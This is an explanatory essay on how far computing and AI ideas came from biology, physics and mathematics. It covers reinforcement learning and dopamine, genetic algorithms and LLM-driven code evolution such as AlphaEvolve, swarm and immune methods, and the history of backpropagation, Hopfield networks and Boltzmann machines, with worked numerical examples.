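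The temporal-difference error behaves the same way. In the example, the error at the reward falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and eventually disappears. After that, if A appears without warning, the predicted reward jumps from 0 to 1, so the error now occurs at the earliest cue. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described this match in 1997.

Barto writes that he and his colleagues developed the algorithms "in total absence of any knowledge" of how these cells behave, which makes the match a clear case of convergence. Dayan and Montague could recognise the signal because the theory already existed, so in this case the idea moved from computing to biology. Barto also warns that the brain's reward system is undoubtedly much more complicated than the algorithms.

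### Replay and distributional learning

Experience replay is a more plausible case of borrowing from the brain. A program stores its experiences and trains on them later. In the example, after one trial B is worth 0.5 and A is still worth 0. If the program replays the stored step from A to B, A rises to 0.25 without any new experience. DeepMind used replay in the program that learned to play Atari games in the 2010s, partly because training on a random mixture of old experiences is more stable than training on a run of nearly identical ones.

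The neuroscientist Matthew Wilson found that rats replay their experiences too. Cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, repeat patterns from the day's activity while the animal sleeps, and sometimes repeat them backwards while it rests. According to the Picower Institute, the MIT centre where Wilson works, DeepMind's head of neuroscience, Matt Botvinick, said this research had directly influenced how programmers designed their algorithms. The institute benefits from that claim, but Botvinick was in a position to know. However, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay as a way to learn more from each experience in 1992, two years before Wilson's first paper on replay during sleep. The biology probably encouraged DeepMind to use the technique, but it was not the original source.

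With distributional reinforcement learning, the idea passed from computing to biology. Ordinary methods predict the average reward, so they give the same value to a guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind had a program learn the whole range of possible rewards instead, and it got better scores on Atari games.

One way to do this is to use many predictors that respond differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose one predictor learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones. Given the even chance of 0 or 10, it settles at 7.5, where its upward and downward adjustments balance. A predictor with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, such predictors describe the spread of rewards as well as the average.

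Dabney and others at DeepMind then asked whether dopamine neurons might do the same. In 2020, with the Harvard neuroscientist Naoshige Uchida, they reported that when the size of a reward was unpredictable, some dopamine cells in mice responded to a middling reward as better than expected and others responded to it as worse. The researchers could roughly reconstruct the range of rewards from the cells' activity. They knew to look for this pattern because engineers had already found a use for it.

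### What language models learn from rewards

In 2026, reinforcement learning is a standard part of training leading language models. Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives it most of its general knowledge. They then have it attempt tasks and reward it for good results, such as an answer that people prefer, a correct solution to a mathematics problem, or code that passes its tests. Models' ability to reason through long problems and work as agents comes largely from this second stage.

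Much of this training does not use temporal-difference learning. In one widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and each correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. The correct answers then score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Subtracting the average resembles Rescorla and Wagner's surprise, but researchers usually justify it on statistical grounds, because it makes the updates less noisy. The method rewards or penalises the whole answer and does not predict how well the model is doing along the way, so its closest precedent in animal research is Thorndike's law of effect.

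## What has computing taken from evolution and other living systems?

Thorndike's cats repeated whatever had worked. Natural selection works similarly across generations. Organisms vary, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. In evolutionary computation, which includes genetic algorithms, people apply this procedure to designs or programs.

Several people started applying ideas from evolution to computing in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly without knowing about one another. The timeline in *Evolutionary Computing* (2014) dates Turing's proposal for a "genetical or evolutionary search" to 1948. In 1957 Alex Fraser, a geneticist working in Australia, published a simulation in which strings of binary digits represented chromosomes. His program recombined the strings and selected the ones with extreme values of a trait. It had most of the parts of a genetic algorithm, but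 Fraser used it to study breeding, not to solve engineering problems.

In Berlin in 1964, the engineering students Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel put a plate made of hinged strips in a wind tunnel. They changed the angles of the hinges at random, kept the new shape if it had less drag, and otherwise went back to the old one. They called this method an evolution strategy. The crooked plate gradually became flat, which they already knew was the shape with the least drag. Schwefel later used the method on a nozzle, for which nobody knew the best shape, and got an odd, bulging design that worked much better than the original.

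Meanwhile, Lawrence Fogel in California hoped to evolve intelligence. He mutated simple abstract machines that read a sequence of symbols and had to predict the next one. At the University of Michigan, John Holland wanted a general theory of how systems adapt, and credited R. A. Fisher's 1930 book on the genetics of natural selection with giving him the idea. Holland's genetic algorithm, described in a 1975 book, took more from biology than the others' methods did. It includes recombination, a specific biological mechanism, whereas the method of the Berlin students, Rechenberg and Schwefel, makes random changes to lists of numbers (Altenberg, 2016, *Evolutionary Computation*), which is closer to a loose analogy with evolution.

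So many people arrived at the idea separately that it would have appeared without any one of them. It is harder to say whether it would have appeared without Darwin, because they all started from evolution. Even the statistician George Box, who in 1957 advised chemical plants to vary their settings slightly and keep whatever improved the output, called his method "evolutionary operation".

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

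David Goldberg's 1989 textbook introduces the genetic algorithm with the toy problem of finding the whole number x from 0 to 31 with the largest square. Each candidate is a string of five binary digits, and its score, or fitness, is x². Goldberg starts with four random strings, whose average fitness is 292.5.

| String | x | Fitness | Share of total | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
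| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% | 1.23 | 1 |

The program first selects parents by making four random draws, in which each string's chance of being drawn equals its share of the total fitness. In Goldberg's example, it draws the best string twice and never draws the worst.

The program then pairs the parents at random. In a step programmers call crossover, it cuts both strings in each pair at the same random place and swaps the ends. Cutting 01101 and 11000 after the fourth digit gives 01100 (12) and 11001 (25). Cutting the other copy of 11000 and 10011 after the second digit gives 11011 (27) and 10000 (16). The average fitness has risen from 292.5 to 438.5, and the best from 576 to 729.

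Finally, the program mutates the offspring by flipping each digit with a small probability. If it flips the third digit of 11011, the result is 11111, or 31, the best possible answer. Goldberg uses a rate of one flip per thousand digits, so a generation of 20 digits averages 0.02 flips, and none happens in his example. Mutation is still useful because selection can leave every string with the same digit at some position, and crossover alone can never bring the other digit back.

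### What Holland's theorem shows

Holland explained the power of his algorithm with templates, which he called schemata. The template 1\*\*\*\* matches every five-digit string that starts with 1. His schema theorem gives a lower limit on the number of strings, on average, that will match a template H in the next generation:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · (f(H) / f̄) · [1 − p_c · δ(H)/(L − 1) − p_m · o(H)]

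Here m(H, t) is the number of strings that match the template now, f(H) is their average fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. The part in square brackets accounts for crossover and mutation breaking the template. Crossover happens with probability p_c and is more likely to break a template when δ(H), the distance between its first and last fixed digits, is large. L is the length of the string. Mutation changes each digit with probability p_m and can break the template at any of its o(H) fixed digits.

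Two of Goldberg's starting strings match 1\*\*\*\*, and their average fitness is 468.5. Crossover cannot break a template with only one fixed digit, so ignoring mutation, the theorem predicts 2 × 468.5/292.5 ≈ 3.2 matching strings in the next generation. Three of the four offspring start with 1.

The schema theorem shows that templates with above-average fitness tend to spread, which is hardly more than a description of selection. It doesn't show that two fit templates will be fit when combined, so it doesn't establish Holland and Goldberg's conclusion that a genetic algorithm finds short, fit pieces and assembles them into better and better solutions. The theorem would hold even if every string had a random score unrelated to its digits, but the algorithm would then do no better than guessing. Altenberg argued in 1995 that the theorem therefore has no implications for how well a genetic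 algorithm performs. For the algorithm to work, fit parents must tend to have fit offspring, and that depends on the problem and on how people encode it.

In the early 1990s Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland himself tested the assembly idea on a problem that should have suited it. A string of 64 digits earned points for each of eight blocks that consisted entirely of ones. The genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 evaluations on average to find the best string. A simple hill climber, which flipped one random digit at a time and kept the change unless the score fell, needed about 6,200. When a string with one good block took over the population, its useless digits spread with it and displaced good blocks at other positions, an effect geneticists call hitchhiking.

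In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready showed that every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Genetic algorithms therefore cannot be proved superior in general, and any advantage they have must come from a match between the method and a particular kind of problem.

### An antenna in orbit, and why networks went another way

Antenna design was one such problem. In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and their colleagues represented each candidate as a short set of building instructions, such as adding a length of wire or turning by some angle. A simulator calculated how each antenna would radiate, and the program scored the result against the mission's requirements.

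The winning antenna looked like a bent paper clip. In tests, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional antennas that a contractor had designed. When NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit, the team evolved a new antenna in about a month. The method suited the task because a computer could score any shape, while engineers had no theory for predicting which shape would work best.

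For a time, evolution also looked promising for training neural networks. In 1989, David Montana and Lawrence Davis used a genetic algorithm to train a network on sonar data, and it did better than backpropagation. But that network had only 126 weights. An evolutionary method gets only a score for each candidate, while backpropagation calculates the direction in which every weight should move, using little more computation than running the network. In a network with a million weights, a small random change typically has only about a thousandth of the effect of an equally large step in the best direction, and half the time it makes the network worse. This gap grows with the size of the network, and later networks were far larger.

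People still try to borrow from evolution. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) used evolution strategies to adjust the weights of language models while the models were solving a problem. The models had about 20 to 30 billion weights, and the researchers believe this is the largest such use of the method on language models. The models' task was to write programs that solve mathematical problems. On a circle-packing problem, evolving the weights improved the average program but not the best one. The researchers found better programs when they made the same random changes to the weights without learning from them, and better ones still when they left the weights unchanged.

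### Language models as a source of mutations

Programs are a more natural target for evolution because their text has no gradient to follow, but a random change usually breaks a program. Around 1990, John Koza worked on genetic programming, which swaps whole branches between programs but still edits code blindly. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so it can generate changes that make sense.

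Google DeepMind used this idea in FunSearch, which it described in 2023. A language model rewrote a short function, a scoring program tested each version, and the better versions went into later prompts. One problem was to find the largest set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. Mathematicians had found a set of 496 points, and FunSearch produced one of 512.

DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, and needs thousands of samples from the language model where FunSearch used millions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

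1. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score any program automatically.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with some other programs as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model suggests edits to the parent.
4. The system runs the edited program, scores it, and adds it to the database.

The database keeps the best candidate of each kind, so that a single approach doesn't take over, and lets separate populations develop as if on different islands. Both are older ideas from evolutionary computation.

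*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the usual procedure is to evolve a program that searches for the answer rather than one that states it. The purpose is to get a lot of lightweight computation out of each resource-intensive call to the language model.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 needed 49. It also found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. A scheduling rule it wrote recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports a 30% reduction in errors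 when detecting genetic variants, and quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones.

### How much of this is due to evolution?

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to find out what each contributes. In the version without evolution, the language model always received the original program instead of its own improved versions. This version did clearly worse on both tasks they tested, matrix multiplication and touching spheres. The experiment shows that building on earlier results helps, but not that a population, an archive or recombination does, because a method that revises a single program also builds on earlier results.

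Other groups tested those parts in 2026, and most of the ones borrowed from biology did poorly. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used open-source systems of the same type. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared one of these, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Asking a language model for many separate programs and keeping the best did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random sample of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, did at least as well on six. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so the exact counts could change. They also found that how a problem was stated mattered more than the choice of method. On one problem, AlphaEvolve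 had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they restated the problem in a better form, every method reached 0.3482.

Hill Sampling, a method from Beck and colleagues, keeps only the best program found so far. It prompts the model for many edits to that program and replaces it with the best result if that result is at least as good. It beat AlphaEvolve very slightly at packing circles, using a much smaller model and running for under five hours on eight graphics processors. It also did slightly better on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but worse on one about sums and differences of sets.

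The most careful comparison is *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* by Xu, Han and colleagues (2026). They gave each method the same number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, on 40 problems from past programming contests. They committed to their predictions before running the experiment.

| Method | Use of earlier programs | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
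|---|---|---|---|
| Best of many | None: every program is a new attempt | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Each prompt includes several from an archive | 27 | 1,402 |
| Separate refinement | Revises one program for six turns, then starts again | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | Starts most later attempts from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

Revising a program in response to its test results raised the score by more than 100 points. The archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, leaving tokens for fewer programs, and each program also improved the score less. Even with twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve scored 108 points below FlashEvolve under a slightly different scoring rule. Passing the best program from one attempt to the next added no measurable benefit, since the difference between the two refinement methods was too small to be meaningful.

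These results don't rule out a benefit from archives on much longer runs. Xu and colleagues used their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, which was still improving when they stopped it. On two other sets of problems, the advantage of refinement over many separate attempts was too small to be sure of. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues found that the ranking of evolutionary methods changes with the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. Reusing good programs can also help a lot on practical tasks. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of control programs for mobile networks, evolution kept improving over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few.

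Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Each run had 100 steps, but the winning program was typically only four to six generations removed from the starting one. AlphaEvolve's matrix program took 15 mutations, so longer chains of improvement are possible.

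The newest systems leave even the selection to the language model. In Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues' *AgentDiscover* (2026), the model has a database of all its past attempts and chooses which ones to look at and what to try next. It can use the selection rules of older evolutionary methods, but doesn't have to. Its programs would have won seven past programming contests against human competitors. The paper also cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies in which none was reliably better than a simple baseline.

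One short procedure has held up in all these tests: change the best design so far, test it, and keep the change if it helps. Beck and colleagues call Hill Sampling a simple evolutionary algorithm, and it is very close to what Rechenberg and Schwefel did in their wind tunnel. But programmers have always revised code by testing it, and they probably would have automated the process without Darwin. The parts that came specifically from biology, such as populations and recombination, have contributed least in these comparisons. The mutations are also no longer blind, because a language model proposes them, and that model is probably the main reason the method now works so well on programs.

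### Epidemics, ants and immune systems

Computer scientists have also borrowed from the spread of disease. In 1987 Alan Demers and his colleagues at Xerox had to keep copies of a directory consistent on hundreds of servers. Sending every change to every server overloaded the network, and some messages got lost. In their solution, each server regularly contacts another at random and passes on any changes, as an infected person passes on a virus. Programmers now call this a gossip protocol. The number of servers that have a change roughly doubles each round at first, so the change reaches a thousand servers in fewer than twenty rounds.

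A server also needs to know when to stop. In one version, whenever it contacts a server that already has the news, it loses interest with probability 1/k. Demers and his colleagues used the mathematics of epidemics to work out s, the fraction of servers that never hear the news:

s = e^(−(k+1)(1−s))

If k is 1, about 20% of the servers miss the update, and if k is 2, about 6% do. An occasional full comparison between pairs of servers catches the rest. Large distributed databases, including Amazon's Dynamo and Apache Cassandra, use gossip to keep track of which machines are working. This may be the most useful borrowing outside evolutionary computation. However, computing borrowed a specific set of equations, and mathematicians had already worked out similar ones for the spread of rumours in the 1960s.

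One method for finding short paths is based on the behaviour of ants. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues connected an ant nest to food by a short bridge and a long one. Ants leave a scented trail, and those on the short bridge got back sooner, so its trail built up faster and attracted most of the others. Marco Dorigo turned this into an optimisation method in the early 1990s, and in 1998 he and Gianni Di Caro applied it to communication networks. Their program, AntNet, sends small packets to random destinations, measures how long they take, and uses the times to adjust how each router chooses routes. It beat several standard methods in simulations. But the internet's main routing protocols still calculate routes from information that routers share explicitly, and ant methods have been used more for scheduling and delivery problems.

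The immune system has to distinguish the body's own cells from invaders. It produces a huge variety of immune cells with random receptors and destroys most of those that react to the body. In 1994 Forrest and her colleagues copied this for computer security. They generated random detectors, deleted any that matched normal activity, and treated a match with any remaining detector as a sign of intrusion. The method worked on small examples, but Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley found in 2001 that real network traffic would require an impractical number of detectors.

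A simpler idea from Forrest's group had more influence. In 1996 the group recorded short sequences of the requests that a program normally makes to the operating system, and raised an alarm when unfamiliar sequences appeared. This method keeps the idea of a "self" but uses hardly any other immunology. In 1987 Dorothy Denning had already proposed detecting intruders by comparing behaviour with a normal profile. The National Research Council lists immune-based security among cases where an inaccurate biological model led to valuable ideas. It says that evolutionary programming also came from an incomplete model. If so, more accurate biological models would not necessarily have led to better computing methods.

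### Cells and objects

Alan Kay, who had studied molecular biology as well as mathematics, thought of a computer program as a community of cells. Each cell keeps its internal workings behind a membrane and communicates by sending messages. At Xerox in the 1970s, he and his colleagues built the Smalltalk language around such units, which he called objects. Object-oriented programming became one of the most common ways to organise software, so this borrowing would count as a breakthrough.

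The Norwegian computer scientists Ole-Johan Dahl and Kristen Nygaard had put objects into their language Simula in the 1960s to simulate things like queues and factories. Kay studied Simula before he designed Smalltalk, and he also compared objects to computers on a network. Bjarne Stroustrup took the classes of C++ from Simula, and Java followed C++. Kay's comparison to cells was therefore not the main source of object-oriented programming, which would have appeared without it, although it might have put less emphasis on messages. Kay borrowed a loose analogy, and none of these cases uses the biological material itself, as DNA computing does.

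### Two algorithms from flies

Two papers in *Science* provide a stronger kind of evidence. In each, researchers started from a problem that computer scientists already understood, studied a fly, and derived a new algorithm from it.

Yehuda Afek and his colleagues (2011) studied how a fruit fly develops its sensory bristles. Within a cluster of similar cells, some become bristle cells and send a signal that stops their neighbours from doing the same. Eventually, no two bristle cells are adjacent, and every remaining cell is next to one. Engineers want the same arrangement, called a maximal independent set, when they choose leaders in a wireless network. They had known fast ways to find one since the 1980s, but those required each device to know how many of its neighbours were still undecided.

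The cells apparently manage without that information. The researchers compared the timing of the cells' decisions with several models and concluded that each cell becomes more likely to volunteer as time passes. In their algorithm, a device volunteers with a low probability that rises over time, and becomes a leader if no neighbour volunteers at the same moment. The algorithm needs only one-bit messages and a rough estimate of the network's size. It was slower than the older methods, but in 2013 Alex Scott, Peter Jeavons and Lei Xu removed most of that disadvantage by letting each device adjust its probability to its neighbours' signals.

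Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha (2017) looked at how a fly recognises similar smells. A smell produces a pattern of activity across about 50 types of neurons. These connect to about 2,000 other cells, each of which adds up the signals from about six randomly chosen types. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5% of these cells, and the hundred or so that remain active act as a label for the smell. Similar smells get overlapping labels, so a fly can apply what it has learned about one to another.

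Search engines have the same problem when they look for similar images or documents. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists had used a method called locality-sensitive hashing, which also combines features at random and gives similar items similar labels. It usually makes the data more compact, whereas the fly expands the data and then keeps only the strongest responses. When Dasgupta and his colleagues added these two steps to the computer method, it found similar items more accurately in collections of images and word data.

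The smell circuit is partly a case of convergence, because computer scientists already had the general method, but the specific mechanisms of expansion and silencing came from the fly. The bristle cells also supplied a specific mechanism. Both are good examples of what advocates of biological inspiration hope for, but they improved existing methods, and no large part of later computing depends on either.

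### Old methods with animal names

Researchers have published dozens of optimisation methods named after wolves, whales, bats, fireflies, cuckoos and other animals. A typical paper describes how the animal hunts or mates, expresses that behaviour in a few equations, and reports that the new method beats older ones on a set of test problems.

Kenneth Sörensen attacked this practice in a 2015 article, *Metaheuristics—the metaphor exposed*. He accepted that some metaphors had been fruitful, such as the cooling metal behind simulated annealing, but objected that the newer papers described familiar procedures in new vocabulary. When each paper uses a different term for candidate solutions, readers can't easily see that two methods are the same. One of his examples was harmony search, supposedly based on improvising jazz musicians. Dennis Weyland had shown in 2010 that it is a special case of the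 evolution strategies of the 1960s and 1970s.

Christian Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Thomas Stützle did the same kind of check on some of the most cited animal methods. They translated the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat and antlion algorithms into ordinary mathematical terms and compared them piece by piece with older work. In the grey wolf algorithm, for example, the three best candidates lead the pack and the others move towards them. Particle swarm optimisation, which dates from 1995 and itself came from models of bird flocks, already moved candidates towards the best positions that they or others had found. The researchers concluded that all six methods reuse ideas from particle swarms and evolutionary algorithms. They also found that the equations often don't match the animal behaviour supposed to justify them.

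A bias towards the centre of the search range partly explains the good test results. Jakub Kudela showed in 2022 that several recently published methods have this bias. Many standard test problems have their best answer exactly at the centre, so these methods get excellent results on them, but not when the answer is moved elsewhere.

In 2022 Claus Aranha and colleagues, including Sörensen, Dorigo and Camacho-Villalón, called on journals to stop accepting methods whose only novelty is a metaphor. The *Journal of Heuristics* already refuses to publish old ideas repackaged in this way. Dorigo's involvement is notable because he owes much of his reputation to a method based on ants. That method at least began with a measured behaviour and an explanation of why the behaviour finds short paths. Methods based on a wolf pack's hierarchy have no comparable reason to produce good solutions to engineering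 problems.

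## Which breakthroughs in AI came from other fields or from within?

People who expect biology to supply the next breakthrough usually cite neural networks, reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms. They less often mention backpropagation, the transformer or the method behind most image generators, although modern AI depends on these at least as heavily. The counterfactual test and the grades of borrowing also apply to these cases, with physics, mathematics or engineering in place of biology.

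### Backpropagation on a two-step chain

To train a network, a program has to find out how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Take a network with one input x, one output y, and one hidden unit h between them:

h = w₁x

y = w₂h

If x is 2 and the weights are 0.5 and 3, then h is 1 and y is 3. Suppose the right answer is 5. A common measure of error is half the squared difference, so here E = ½(3 − 5)² = 2. Backpropagation starts from this error and works backwards:

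| Effect on the error of a small change in | Calculation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| The output y | 3 − 5 | −2 |
| The second weight w₂ | −2 × h | −2 |
| The hidden unit h | −2 × w₂ | −6 |
| The first weight w₁ | −6 × x | −12 |

The slope of −12 means that a tiny increase in w₁ reduces the error by about twelve times that amount. If the program moves each weight by 0.01 times its slope, in the direction that lowers the error, w₁ rises to 0.62 and w₂ to 3.02. The output becomes 3.74 and the error falls to 0.79.

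To get the slope for w₁, the program reused the −6 it had already calculated for h. In a larger network a hidden unit feeds many later units, so the program adds up its effects through all of them:

∂E/∂hᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · ∂E/∂aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the weighted sum that enters a later unit j, and wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j. A program could instead change one weight at a time and rerun the network, but with a million weights it would need a million extra runs for a single training step. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) quotes the optimisation expert Philip Wolfe's observation that calculating a function together with all its slopes usually takes only about 1.5 times as much work as calculating the function alone. The program does need extra memory, because it has to keep intermediate results like h for the backward pass.

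### Flight paths and rounding errors

The calculation is the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676, carried out in an efficient order. That order was discovered repeatedly by people who needed it.

In the early 1960s, Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson were looking for the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. A rocket's final position depends on how it steers at every moment, so they worked backwards from the end of the flight to find how a small change at each moment would alter the result. In 1962, Stuart Dreyfus derived their formulas from the chain rule. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that training a neural network is a standard problem of this type, and that neural-network researchers had rediscovered the same formulas.

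Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, wanted to know how much each rounding error in a computer's calculation would affect the final answer. Working this out requires the same slopes. He told Griewank that the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park in 1970. His master's thesis did not mention neural networks, and he did not promote the method as a way to calculate slopes with little computation, so few people noticed it. Griewank also found versions from chemical engineering, circuit design and compiler design. Griewank himself had rediscovered the method in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose slopes took much more computation than the function itself.

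Historians of backpropagation disagree about who deserves credit for it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), credits Linnainmaa with the first explicit and efficient version for networks structured like neural networks. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces its essence to earlier work on optimal control by the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin. The choice hardly matters for the forecast about biology, because neither Linnainmaa nor Pontryagin was studying brains.

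AI researchers did not get backpropagation from control theory either. According to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, a history that draws heavily on interviews, Rumelhart began in 1982 with Widrow and Hoff's rule for training a single layer. He worked out how to train several layers as if they were linear, added smooth nonlinear functions to the units, and only then recognised the result as ordinary gradient descent. Hinton at first argued that it wouldn't work. Synced (2020) reported that Hinton, in a dispute over credit, said he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation and credited Rumelhart.

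In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams added a demonstration of the procedure. They trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The network had to complete facts such as who Colin's aunts are. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. Some hidden units represented a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family, although the input did not state these. The researchers concede at the end of the paper that the procedure is "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

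So many people discovered backpropagation independently that it would have appeared without any one of them, and without neuroscience. It passes the counterfactual test more clearly than any of the biological cases.

### Did Freud inspire it?

Paul Werbos, one of the inventors of backpropagation, described how to train multilayer networks with it in the early 1970s, as a graduate student at Harvard. In *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, he calls it a mathematical translation of Sigmund Freud's ideas about psychic energy. He explains the connection in a 2025 blog post, *How Freud Gave Us Backpropagation and Links to Jung*. As he understood Freud, if a person learns that A causes B, an association runs forwards from A to B, and a chemical form of psychic energy flows backwards from B's neuron to A's. Werbos had heard about Freud's theories from a school friend whose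 father was a neurologist.

He probably didn't make this story up later, because he has told it consistently since at least the 1990s and says that a paper he published in 1968 already proposed putting Freud's theory into mathematical form. His dates are less consistent. He writes in the blog post that he knew by 1964 how Freud's idea related to calculating slopes, but in the earlier account he was still hoping in 1968 that somebody could translate it.

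Freud gave Werbos the direction of the flow, but not the rule for how much should flow, which makes backpropagation work. Werbos had studied Hebb's proposal that connections strengthen between cells that are active together. He realised that such a rule only measures correlations and can't match even simple linear regression, so he concluded that he needed derivatives. He later proved a version of the chain rule for any system of differentiable calculations. In Mind Matters News' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he says Freud came first, then an algorithm, then the mathematics. He first used the method on econometric models, not neural networks. Freud's contribution was therefore a loose analogy from a psychological theory whose "energy" nobody had measured in a neuron.

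Werbos also recalls that Larry Ho, who wrote a standard textbook on optimal control with Bryson, told him in about 1970 that the algorithm would never work.

### When the biological model got in the way

The McCulloch-Pitts neuron may even have delayed backpropagation. Suppose the hidden unit in the worked example could output only 0 or 1, like a McCulloch-Pitts neuron. A small change in w₁ would then almost always leave h unchanged, so the slope would be zero and no information about the error would reach w₁. Widrow and Hoff spent years trying to train two layers of such units. Widrow later said that backpropagation could not have worked with them, because it needs a smooth function.

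Werbos took a plan for artificial neurons with smoothly varying outputs to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. As Werbos remembers it, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron sends a 1 or a 0, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who contradicted the biologists. In the 1980s, none of Hinton's ten students would program backpropagation, partly because they thought units that send real numbers were unrealistic, so Hinton wrote the program himself in a weekend.

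Liu suspects that this picture of the neuron misled the first generation of researchers, but thinks bad luck is a likelier explanation. Some of them may also have wanted to match digital computers. Werbos had a biological argument too, since recordings showed neurons firing in volleys whose strength varied continuously. His critics used an already outdated biological model to reject a method that worked.

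### Magnets, cooling metal and memory

Physics has a stronger claim than biology to several methods. In simulated annealing, the source is a metal that cools. If it cools slowly, its atoms settle into an orderly arrangement with low energy, and if it cools quickly, they get stuck in a worse one. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi at IBM used this to arrange components on computer chips. Their program makes a random change and keeps it if the cost falls. If the cost rises by ΔE, it still keeps the change with probability

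P = e^(−ΔE/T)

where T is an artificial temperature that the program gradually lowers. At a temperature of 4, it accepts a change that raises the cost by 2 about 61% of the time. At 0.5, it does so less than 2% of the time. Early on, the program can therefore climb out of a mediocre arrangement that would trap a hill climber. The formula came from a 1953 program for simulating atoms, so the IBM group borrowed a specific mechanism. Simulated annealing became a standard tool for design and scheduling, though little of today's AI depends on it.

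John Hopfield, a physicist who had moved into biology, wanted to know how a brain recalls a whole memory from part of it. In his 1982 network, every unit is connected to every other, and each is in one of two states, written here as +1 and −1. An atom in a simple model of a magnet likewise points up or down and pushes its neighbours to agree or disagree with it. Hopfield could therefore give the network an energy:

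E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of units, s is a unit's state and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. To store a pattern, the program sets each weight to the product of the two units' states in that pattern. With three units and the pattern (+1, −1, +1), the weight between the first and third units is +1 and the other two are −1. The stored pattern has an energy of −3. If the network starts from a damaged version, (+1, +1, +1), its energy is +1. The second unit receives −1 from each of the others, so it flips to −1, which restores the stored pattern. Each flip lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged, so the network always settles. If it stores too many patterns, however, it can settle on a wrong one.

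Hopfield applied the mathematics of magnets to a question from the study of memory. His rule for storing patterns is a form of Hebb's rule. But he gave up some biological realism to use the physics, because the energy argument requires each connection to be equally strong in both directions, which is natural for atoms but not for neurons.

Hinton learned about Hopfield's network and simulated annealing in 1982 and combined them. In the resulting Boltzmann machine, which he developed with Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley, units switch on and off at random, and a state with energy E occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). Training adjusts each weight in proportion to

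(how often the two units are on together with data present) − (how often they are when the network runs freely)

The Boltzmann machine's learning rule adjusts each connection using only information about the two units it joins, and Hinton thought that this must be how the brain works. But when he ran simulations, learning was extremely slow because the rule subtracts one noisy measurement from another. Sejnowski found backpropagation about ten times faster. A simplified Boltzmann machine helped to revive interest in deep networks in 2006, but within a few years researchers could train such networks without it.

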